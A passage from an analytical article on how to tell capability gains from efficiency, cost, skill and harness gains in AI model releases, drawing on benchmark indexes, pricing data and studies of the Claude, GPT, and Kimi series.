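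The test also has a ceiling, which can hide a capability gain completely. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on the index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, a result Willison quoted that day. The new model looked like a pure efficiency gain, and an expensive one. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a new version. The new version dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which the best models were already close to the maximum score, added two harder tests of professional work, and gave more weight to questions that Artificial Analysis keeps private. Astra now led Sol by four points. By 9 September, when Astra scored 53, the lead was six.

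Neither model had changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the two scored 96.0% and 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, which left little room for a difference. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, they scored 64.6% and 22.4%. A company that revises its index just after a launch could make a model look better or worse than it is. Here the revision removed a test that could no longer separate the models, and OpenAI's results on harder tests agree with the revised index.

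When work has a deadline, the limit that matters may be time rather than tokens or money. In OpenAI's simulations of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75. If the work has to be finished within an hour, Sol's slower successes don't count, and a faster model can complete tasks that Sol couldn't finish in time at its normal speed, however much was spent on it.

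A newer model can also take longer per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5 averaged 36.2 minutes per task at maximum effort on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, while Opus 4.8 averaged 24.1. At the third-highest of its five effort settings, Opus 5 still took 25.7 minutes. A user with half an hour per task might have to choose a lower setting and give up part of the improvement.

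For tasks like these, the evaluator should plot the curve against minutes. Money still affects the result, because users can pay for speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Users can also run several attempts in parallel, which uses more tokens but hardly more time. For example, Opus 4.5 scored higher than any applicant ever had on a two-hour exam that Anthropic gives for one engineering job. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* notes that the model used parallel computation, so its result depends on a large token budget as well as a short deadline.

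Finally, using the saved tokens for more attempts does not turn an efficiency gain into a capability gain, because the old model can retry too. In the invented example, version A uses 25,000 tokens for a 60% chance of success, so it can make four attempts with the tokens the old model needs for one. If the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a correct answer, at least one of the four will succeed 97% of the time, which is far above the ceiling of 62%. But the old model could match that rate by making four attempts with 400,000 tokens. If retries are allowed, they belong in the curves of both versions. Both ceilings then rise, and A still needs a quarter as many tokens for the same success rate.

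Repeated attempts at a task aren't independent, as OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench show. The benchmark asks a model to work out what a program does without its source code. Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved about 96% within four attempts. It solved 68.7%, so it mostly failed the same tasks again. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

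One attempt by Astra therefore beat four by Sol. On the Intelligence Index, an Astra attempt cost about 1.6 times as much as a Sol attempt, so if the ratio is similar here, the four Sol attempts also cost more. This is good evidence of a capability gain, especially since Sol gained so little from retrying that many more attempts might not have closed the gap either.

Retrying also requires some way to pick the right answer. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, gave a small open model 100 grade-school maths problems. It solved 58 in one try. With four further samples per problem, 79 problems had at least one correct answer among the four, but taking the most common answer solved only 62, which is not a statistically significant improvement on 58. In programming, tests can often identify the correct attempt. A user who asks for legal advice or a business plan has no such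 check, and gets much less from cheap retries. (The same issue comes up in studies that sample a base model many times to find out what RL added to it.)

### What recent releases show

Anthropic published scores for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at two effort settings on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems reported in open-source software. At medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched the best score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 76% fewer output tokens, an efficiency gain of about 4.2-fold at that score, which is close to version A. At its highest effort, it scored 4.3 percentage points more than Sonnet 4.5 and still used 48% fewer tokens.

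The second result also suggests a capability gain. Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet's best score with about half the tokens, so a larger budget can't explain the difference. The gain would be purely in efficiency only if Sonnet could have scored another 4.3 points with more tokens than Anthropic gave it, which is possible, though "best score" suggests otherwise.

The choice of baseline matters more. Anthropic compared Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5, a model from its cheaper line, rather than with the previous Opus. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 therefore meant moving to a higher product tier as well as a newer model. Artificial Analysis provides a comparison with the previous Opus: its index at the time scored Opus 4.1 at 59 and Opus 4.5 at 70. Both belong to the Claude 4 series by name, so this was a large rise within a nominal generation, though it came about halfway through rather than at the end.

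A model that uses fewer tokens can also cost more to run. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* compares the cost of running that index on three rival models. Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens, GPT-5.1 used 81 million and Gemini 3 Pro used 92 million. But Opus 4.5 cost $1,498 to test, against $859 for GPT-5.1 and $1,201 for Gemini 3 Pro, because Anthropic charged more per token. Opus 4.5 was the most efficient of the three when score was plotted against tokens, but the least efficient when score was plotted against cost.

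Releases from the second half of 2026 show the same mixture of gains. The table gives changes in Intelligence Index scores at maximum effort. The row for GPT-6.1 Sol comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). The company revised the index several times over these months, so points in different rows are not quite equivalent.

| New version | Earlier version | Change in score | Change in cost per task |
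|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Claude Opus 4.8 | +5 | +13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | Claude Fable 5 | +4 | +20% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | +6 | about +60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (September) | GPT-6 Sol | +4 | −31% |

In the first three rows, the new version scored higher and cost more. Higher spending alone doesn't explain Opus 5's gain. At its second- and third-highest settings, it beat Opus 4.8's best score at a lower cost, so its curve was higher at the same budget. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, a set of hard software tasks, at a lower cost per task.

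The sceptic has a better case with Fable 5.1, which used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5. Across the five settings on Fable 5.1's curve, an elevenfold increase in tokens raised the score by eight points. At that average rate, 1.7 times as many tokens would add slightly under two points, and probably less near the top, where the curve is flatter. By this rough estimate, at least two of the four points came from a better model. Artificial Analysis also found that for every model setting that scored above a moderate level, including Fable 5's best, some setting of Fable 5.1 scored at least as high with no more tokens. So the curve moved both up and to the left within one nominal generation. Users who compared the two versions only at maximum effort saw both the score and token use rise, and could easily have attributed the whole gain to the extra tokens.

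Two accurate reports about GPT-6 Astra's cost can seem to conflict. OpenAI tells developers that in several evaluations Astra's estimated cost per task was lower than that of earlier models, despite its higher price per token. Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost about 60% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol on the whole index, and about 15% more on a separate index of coding agents. OpenAI had set Astra's price per token at two and a half times Sol's, and on both indexes Astra's lower token use offset only part of the increase. The size of that offset depends on the tasks. Astra's advantage over Fable 5.1 was much clearer, since it reached the same score with 27,000 output tokens per task instead of 78,000, at about 40% of the cost.

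The highest-effort scores are often the closest published measure of a model's maximum capability, but they are hard to interpret without token counts. Anthropic reports that, with both models at their highest available effort, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on the benchmark of scientific research tasks, up from 52.6% for Fable 5.1, and 69.9% on a software engineering benchmark, up from 56.3%. Anthropic's table doesn't show how many tokens either model used, but gains of that size are unlikely to come from extra tokens alone, given how little the last step of effort added to Fable 5.1's score on the Intelligence Index.

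### How fast the cost of a fixed score falls

When developers move the curve to the left or cut their prices, the same score costs less. Costs fell quickly in autumn 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task on the Intelligence Index. GPT-6.1 Sol, released 26 days after Astra, scored one point less at $0.72 per task. On 17 November, eleven weeks after Astra's release, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Sol level with Astra at about 15% of the cost.

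Astra is OpenAI's premium line and Sol is its everyday one. A premium model is often the first to reach a score, at a high price, and a cheaper line then catches up. Measuring from the premium model's launch therefore captures the steepest part of the fall in price. Projecting this fall over a year, which would give a drop of about ten-thousandfold, would be a mistake.

Comparing Sol models with each other gives a slower rate. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.99 per task. Less than three months later, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 and scored five points higher. OpenAI had halved the price per token between the two, which alone would have cut the cost to about $1.00. Most of the saving therefore came from a pricing decision, which may reflect cheaper computation, competition or a thinner profit margin. GPT-6.1 Sol also cost less than GPT-6 Sol despite using 10–30% more output tokens, partly because OpenAI halved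 the price of input that a model has already read, and agents reread a great deal.

Over longer periods, the best-known estimate is that the price of a given benchmark score falls about tenfold per year. The figure comes from *The Price of Progress*, as cited by Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about software, and covers frontier tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Kaliaperumal gives a much slower decline for the price of a million input tokens, from $60 for GPT-3 in 2020 to $1 for GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, or about twofold per year. The two figures are compatible because a token from 2026 is cheaper than one from 2020 and also comes from a far better model, and only the tenfold estimate counts both changes.

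Models with the same average score across many tests can still have different abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, its budget model, eleven weeks after GPT-5.5, then its flagship, at a fifth of the price per token. Kaliaperumal stresses that Luna beat GPT-5.5 on 7 of 10 tests of agentic and professional work, but across all 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both models, Luna won 9 and lost 14. On a test of recalling details from very long texts, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. If Luna used a similar number of tokens, it cut the cost of flagship quality by about 80% in under three months for some office work, but not for work with very long documents.

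A rapid fall in cost is also not evidence that peak capability has stopped rising. On the same day that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the old Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than the old Astra at a 20% lower price per token. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both new models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. A customer who moved from the old Astra to the new Sol would have noticed a much smaller bill and about the same quality of work, and only customers who kept paying for Astra could have seen the improvement.

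## How much of an improvement comes from skills, tools and the harness rather than the model?

People usually use a model inside a harness, often with skills installed, and developers keep changing all three. A new harness or skill can raise or lower the whole performance curve while the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) stay the same. This matters a lot late in a generation, because a user may credit the model with a gain that came from the harness, or miss a real gain in the model because they are using an old harness.

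### How an agent loads a skill

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* uses the example of filling in a PDF form. Claude already understood PDFs well but had little ability to edit them. The skill is a folder with a main instruction file, a separate file about forms, and a short program that lists a form's fields. An agent uses it like this:

1. At the start of a session, the harness puts the name and a short description of every installed skill into the model's context, the text the model can see.
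2. The user asks for a completed form. If the model judges that a description fits the request, it opens the main instruction file.
3. Those instructions point to the file about forms, which the model opens only if it needs it.
4. The model has the harness run the program. The list of fields enters the context, but the program and the PDF don't have to.
5. The model fills in the form with the instructions in view.

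A model's output depends on its weights and its context, and the skill changes only the context. The program also does a job that the model might have done unreliably by itself.

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compared runs with and without skills to find out why skills help. It attributes 65.7% of the cases where they helped to steadier procedure and only 4.5% to facts supplied by the skill. Skills seem mostly to make a model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do.

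### What the harness adds

A model can only produce text. The harness puts together the context, sends it to the model, carries out any action specified in the model's output, adds the result to the context and repeats. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into six functions: presenting feedback, choosing what goes into the context, controlling retries and stopping, executing actions, storing memory and files, and enforcing permissions and budgets.

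Each function of a harness can change the result. A model that can access files and run code can test its work. Memory lets it reuse what it learned in an earlier session. Some harnesses also let a model hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which are other copies of itself.

A harness's time limit on commands can decide whether a task succeeds. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, to move some text in an image. Both times the model wrote a command that left the image editor waiting forever for input. The harness Pi sets no default time limit on commands, so the run hung until the 40-minute deadline and failed. The harness openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned an error, which prompted the model to work out what had gone wrong. It found that the editor had, by luck, already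 saved the image, then checked the image and passed.

### The same model with and without skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from fields such as natural science, finance and software engineering. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist between one and four hours. Each combination attempted each task three times with no skills and three times with skills that experts had chosen for that task. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

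Skills raised scores by 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. The researchers think skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in pretraining data. On 13 tasks, skills lowered the average score, for example by prescribing a more elaborate method than the task needed. Skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered scores by 8 to 12 points compared with using no skills in the three combinations tested.

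Whether these gains carry over to ordinary use depends on how closely the skills fit the tasks. The benchmark's rules forbid skills that contain a task's answer, but Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, argue that some skills come close to containing it. One task asks which days a set of river stations flooded. The three skills provided for it name the data service to use, give the address of the flood thresholds and include code for counting the days.

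They repeated 84 of the tasks under more realistic conditions. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| What the model had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Expert-chosen skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| The same skills, with the model free to ignore them | 51.2% |
| The same skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A library of 34,000 skills to search, including the expert-chosen ones | 40.1% |
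| The library without the expert-chosen skills | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

A 20-point gain shrank to three points, and two weaker models fell slightly below their no-skill scores when the library had no expert-chosen skills. Liu and colleagues found a larger gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with no skills written for it. Opus 4.6's score rose from 57.7% to 65.5% when it searched the library and adapted what it found to each task. Part of that gain may come from the extra work the model did before starting, rather than from the skills.

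The results for public programming skills are worse. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 of them in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, writing ten tasks for each based on what the skill claimed to teach. They loaded the skill at the start of the run, so the agent didn't have to find it. Over 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% without the skill to 76.9% with it. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and 92 had no significant effect.

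Ten tasks per skill is a small sample, so some of the 92 may have modest effects. On the other hand, 98 tests at the 5% level would produce about five significant results by chance alone, so finding six is weak evidence. The best skill does look real. It added 17.7 points by getting agents to use the expected software library, which went unused in half of the runs without the skill. The worst skill lowered scores by 17.0 points, and Han and colleagues saw templates in harmful skills override explicit task instructions. All three models in this study were well below the frontier.

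Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) have since designed a stricter test, *SkillBuffBench*, and published the design in November 2026, before they had results. They plan to compare 11 models in four harnesses, with no skills, expert-chosen skills or a searchable skill library, and with memory on and off. They separate memory from skills because an agent that can read notes from its first attempt may do better on the second because of the notes alone.

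### The same model in different harnesses

In 2025 the choice of harness could halve a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the problems in a harness built for software repair and 34% in a general one. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively.

Several studies from 2026 ran all their models in the same set of harnesses. Two of them, one by Li, Zhou and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues, included a version of Terminal-Bench. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used simulated office and software work, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used software repairs.

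| Study | Models × harnesses | Tasks | Gap between a model's best and worst harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | 5 × 4 | 63 (Terminal-Bench 4) | 6 to 27 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 × 4 | 89 (Terminal-Bench 2) | 3 to 18 points |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 × 7 | 274 | 5 to 10 points for nine models, 39 for one |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 642 | 1 to 8 points |

These gaps are somewhat inflated because luck usually helps the best of several noisy scores and hurts the worst. With 63 tasks and one run of each, a score near 50% has a standard error of about six points, so the smaller gaps in the first row may be due to chance. It is hard to explain the largest gap by chance, since Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of the tasks in the OpenHands harness and 30% in Pi.

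GPT-6 Astra showed the opposite pattern, scoring 49% in OpenHands and 60% in Pi. Two careful users could therefore disagree about which model is better, and each be right about their own harness. The developer's own harness was not reliably the best. Opus 5 scored higher in OpenHands than in Claude Code, and Astra higher in Pi than in OpenAI's Codex, though both differences could be due to chance.

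Dan and colleagues found much smaller effects. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. However, the models solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, which left a better harness little room to raise the score. The harness had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in a more basic harness, with similar scores, which is an efficiency gain from the harness.

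Stronger models may depend less on the harness. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores had scores that varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76). The 39-point gap was for Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for users to run on their own hardware. But even Opus 5, a very strong model, scored 27 points lower in the wrong harness.

Some harness changes have little effect on scores. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that one redesign changed the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by between −1.5 and +2.3 points. Large reported gains can be misleading if the developer tuned the harness on the test tasks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) includes one harness tuned this way and warns against comparing that harness's results directly with those of the others.

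### Compute-equivalent gain

Before such experiments were common, researchers tried to express these gains in a single unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with computation C reaches a higher score once it has some enhancement, and that without the enhancement a model would need computation C′ to reach that score. Then:

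compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

For example, the small model Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. On those tests, learning to use tools was therefore worth more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. Most of the enhancements in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase, and they usually took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training.

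A gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the computation. Training on examples of instruction-following produced a gain of more than 3,900 on tests of that skill and no gain on many other language tests. Because Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers, many are only lower bounds. They also counted further training together with prompts, tools and harnesses, so the measure doesn't separate changes to the model's weights from changes outside the model.

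The unit is hard to apply to current models because it requires a series of comparable models whose training compute is known. Later studies of skills and harnesses mostly report percentage-point differences between paired runs instead. Li, Liu and colleagues still make a looser version of the old comparison, noting that MiniMax M2.7 with skills scored 34.9%, slightly more than the stronger model GLM 5.1 without them (32.7%).

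Some of the 2023 enhancements have since become part of the model. In 2023, asking a model to think step by step was a prompting trick, worth more than 9 on many tests. Developers now use RL to train models to reason this way without a prompt. So the same ability can count as a gain from the prompt in one year and from the model in another.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose a developer releases a new model and a new harness on the same day, and an evaluator tests all four combinations on the same tasks. These numbers are invented:

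| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 60% |
| New model | 52% | 66% |

Changing both the model and the harness adds 16 points. If the evaluator changes the model first, the model adds 2 points and the harness then adds 14. If the evaluator changes the harness first, the harness adds 10 points and the model then adds 6. The model's share is therefore 2 or 6 points, depending only on the order.

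The difference between those answers is the part that belongs to the combination:

66 − 60 − 52 + 50 = 4 points

The new model alone adds 2 points, the new harness alone adds 10, and using both adds 4 more than the sum of those gains. Averaging over the two orders in which they could be introduced credits the model with 4 points and the harness with 12, but this splits the extra 4 points equally without showing that each caused half of them.

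Yao et al. and Zhang et al. measure the same effect slightly differently. They take the score of one model-harness pairing, subtract the model's average and the harness's average, and add the overall average. For the new model in the new harness, that gives 66 − 59 − 63 + 57 = 1. In a two-by-two table, this figure is always a quarter of the other measure, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Users of these products would report different things. Someone who kept the old harness would go from 50% to 52% and probably see a stall. Someone who already had the new harness would go from 60% to 66%. Someone who changed both the model and the harness would see a jump of 16 points and might credit the model with all of it. The reports of a step change in November 2025 carry the same risk.

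The SkillsBench results contain real tables of this kind, with skills in place of the new harness. All of these runs used OpenHands:

| Upgrade | Old model, no skills | New model, no skills | Old model, skills | New model, skills | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 42.1% | 45.7% | 53.1% | 54.1% | −2.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 to M3 | 18.1% | 29.7% | 34.9% | 53.0% | +6.5 |

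The first row fits the complaint about late versions quite well. Moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 added 3.6 points without skills and 1.0 with them, while skills added 8 to 11 points to either model. The combination could be negative if the newer model already followed some of the procedures that the skills teach, and positive, as with MiniMax, if the stronger model were better at following the instructions.

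But each score comes from only 261 runs. If those runs were independent, the margin of error would be roughly 8 points on the difference between two scores and 11 or 12 on the combination. The combination could therefore be positive or negative in either row, and Opus 4.8 could be several points better than these results suggest. The gain from skills on Opus 4.7 is more certain, and larger than the measured gain from the upgrade.

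### Is it the model's gain if it needs a better harness?

In the invented table, the new model beats the old model by 2 points in the old harness and by 6 points in the new harness. We can reasonably count all 6 points as a capability gain, because both models used the same new harness and only the weights can explain the difference. A poor harness can hold down a model's best score, just as a small token budget can. Testing the new model only in the old harness would make a stall look more likely than it is.

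The main difficulty is that the developer may have designed the new harness around the new model. Another harness might bring the old model to 63%, which would reduce the gain to 3 points. Evaluators can't try every harness, but they can put equal effort into finding a good one for each version. For a company that can't replace its harness, the relevant gain is 2 points.

A gain is harder to attribute when the developer trains the model to use a particular harness. The training changes the weights, so in one sense the gain belongs to the model. But the model may have learned to solve harder problems, or only to use that harness's commands correctly.

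*Polar* (2026) reports that RL inside the Codex harness raised a small Qwen model's score from 3.8% to 26.4%. Before this training, the same model scored 34.6% in Qwen Code, its native harness, and RL there raised its score only to 35.2%. Most of the 22.6-point gain in Codex therefore probably came from learning an unfamiliar interface.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) gives better evidence of improved problem-solving. A larger Qwen model scored 57.2% to 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified before RL, depending on which of three harnesses it used, and 66.6% to 70.4% afterwards. Its worst score after RL was higher than its best score before, so the gain can't come entirely from learning to use an awkward harness.

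Moving a trained model to a different harness helps tell these cases apart. *CoTrace* (2026) trained a model and its harness together. In the baseline harness, the trained versions did little better than the original model on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The original solved an average of 18.7 of 89 tasks, and a version trained on examples solved 18.3. That version solved 35.0% of a set of software repair tasks in its own harness, but 24.7% in a minimal third-party harness.

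A poor result in an unfamiliar harness doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, though. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) found that presenting the choices differently, without changing which was best, could make a trained model fail most tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this by training a model across many small, varied harnesses so that what it learns carries over to new ones.

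Training can also move a gain from a skill into the model's weights. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) found that models trained with the help of skills kept the benefit after the researchers removed the skills, so that gain now belongs to the model. The models still needed the harness's specially developed tools for their full performance, so a customer who uses a model without those tools won't get all of the improvement.

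## Do benchmark records show capability levelling off within generations?

An index built from many benchmarks is a better check on a stall than any one person's tasks, because no single test determines the result. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is the most useful one for this question, since it covers nearly every important model released since early 2023. Its scores don't support the claim that capability generally stalls late in a generation. They show some slow periods, including one in spring 2026, when users were complaining about Claude Opus. But the margin of error on a score is almost as large as the gain from a typical update, so most of these slow periods could be noise.

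### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model *m* gets an ability C, and each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is:

score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ, called a sigmoid, is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The more the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, the shallower the slope.

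The curve shows how a nearly solved benchmark can make progress appear to stall. If the slope is 1, a model scores 50%, and each of its next four versions adds one unit of ability, their scores will be 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3, although ability rises by the same amount each time. The index corrects for this as long as it also includes harder benchmarks, where the same versions are still on the steep part of the curve.

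A computer fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Two models can be compared without sharing a benchmark if other models' scores connect the benchmarks they took. The scale is arbitrary because adding a constant to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

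The ECI formula has no term for tokens, money or time, so a version that matches its predecessor's scores with a quarter of the tokens gets the same ECI. This makes the index suitable for testing whether capability stalls, since that claim is only about the best score a model can reach.

The index records ceilings only approximately, because models are tested with different amounts of computation. Ho and colleagues list GPT-5 at high effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens for thinking, but the newer Claude Opus 4 with only 16,000. Opus 4 scored about one ECI point higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and might have done better with an equal budget. OpenAI's Pro versions, which spend more computation on each answer, are listed separately in the current table. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 and plain GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, a gap as large as the gain from a typical update. Comparing GPT-5.5 Pro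 with the later GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 161.1, would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's models had got slightly worse.

Harnesses can affect the index too, because some of its data come from outside testers who didn't use the same harness for every model. A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If a new version improved mainly at coding, its index score would understate the improvement a programmer might notice.

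### Claude Opus

These are the scores that Epoch AI had on 1 September 2026. The last column converts each gain to a yearly rate.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Points per year since previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.02 | 140.9–144.5 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.44 | 142.3–146.2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.97 | 148.0–152.7 | 18 |
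| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 154.98 | 153.3–156.6 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.93 | 154.1–157.7 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.73 | 155.6–159.8 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.59 | 158.9–164.7 | 25 |

A comparison that starts with Opus 4.5 shows the pattern that disappointed users describe. Growth was 25 points a year up to Opus 4.6, 9 points a year from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, and 25 points a year again with Opus 5, which began a new generation in name. The timing also fits the warm reception of Opus 4.6 and the cool reception of Opus 4.7.

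However, much of this pattern depends on the score of Opus 4.6. If that score is too high, the early rate looks too fast and the late rate too slow. A true score of 153.5 would be within the interval and would make the rates 18 and 14 points a year, which is hardly a slowdown. If the errors in the scores are independent, the two measured rates differ by 16 points a year, give or take about 19. Models that took many of the same tests probably share some error, so the real margin of error may be smaller.

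The evidence is weaker for the strong form of the claim, that capability stops growing within a generation. The score rose by 2.75 points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, with a margin of error of about 2.6, so growth over those sixteen weeks was probably slow but probably not zero.

The starting point matters even more. By name, the generation began with Opus 4, not Opus 4.5. The score rose by 7.0 points in the 186 days from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, and by 7.8 points in the 185 days from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, so progress didn't slow over the Claude 4 series as a whole. Starting with Opus 4.5 would make sense if that version had a new base model, but its name doesn't indicate one.

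### Other generations

The same comparison is possible for three other series. Moonshot, a Chinese company, makes the Kimi models.

| Series, by name | Earlier period | Points per year | Later period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 (186 days) | 14 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 (185 days) | 15 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 (126 days) | 10 | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol (126 days) | 13 |
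| GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the first GPT-4o (426 days) | 2 | First to last GPT-4o (191 days) | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | K2 to K2.5 (199 days) | 14 | K2.5 to K2.7 Code (136 days) | 6 |

The GPT-5 series is a clear counterexample to the strong form of the claim. Its score rose by 4.6 points, with a margin of error of about 3.4, in the 126 days up to GPT-5.6 Sol, the last new version in the table before GPT-6. The series gained less in its first 126 days, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

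Grouping the models by base model gives a less clear result. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are new models, which would split the series into at least three groups. In the first group, GPT-5.1 came out 98 days after GPT-5 and scored 149.6, compared with GPT-5's 150. The top of GPT-5.1's interval is 150.8, so any gain was probably under one point, while the industry's usual pace would have added nearly four. This is the index's best evidence of a flat period, because the interval is narrow enough to rule out a modest gain.

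The later groups are harder to judge. GPT-5.4 scored 3.2 points more than GPT-5.2, but its base model may be newer, since pretraining loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.4 points more than GPT-5.5, which is within the 3.8-point margin of error. Two or three releases are too few to show whether growth slowed within a group.

The GPT-4 series is the clearest case of a long plateau under one name. Its score rose from 126.19 in March 2023 to 129.36 for the last GPT-4o in November 2024, or about 2 points a year. The best models outside the series improved much faster, and the series went from about three points above the trend line for models of its time to more than four points below it. But it improved slowly from the start, so it doesn't show a late slowdown. The March 2023 score is also uncertain by about five points either way.

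OpenAI was making fast progress during this plateau, but released the results under a different model name. Its reasoning model o1 came out a month after the last GPT-4o and scored 142.7, 13 points higher. AI Futures Project thinks an early version of o3, the successor to o1, was built on GPT-4o's base model. If o1 was too, one of the largest gains in the index came from further training of that base model, while GPT-4o itself was barely improving.

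Kimi K2 fits the users' account best. Its rate of improvement more than halved, its last version scored half a point less than the one before, and Kimi K3 arrived 34 days later with a score 6.8 points higher. But there are other explanations here too, because the early period includes the one-time switch to a reasoning model, K2 Thinking, and the last version was specialised for code.

### Releases since September 2026

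GPT-6 Astra set a record on the index when it came out in September. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 166, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra improved on Sol by about four points in eight weeks, or roughly 26 points a year, though the four-point gain could be off by up to a point either way because of rounding. Astra's name marks it as a new generation, and its rate of improvement was similar to that of the fastest steps within the Claude 4 series.

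Sol's score had been 161.1 in the table from 1 September. Scores change as new results enter the fit, so comparing scores from different editions of the index is unreliable, and the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is hard to measure. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in the earlier table. If its score later rose by as much as Sol's did, Fable 5.1 scored between 0.4 points lower and 1.6 points higher than Fable 5, after about three months. At the industry's usual pace, it would have gained three or four points in that time.

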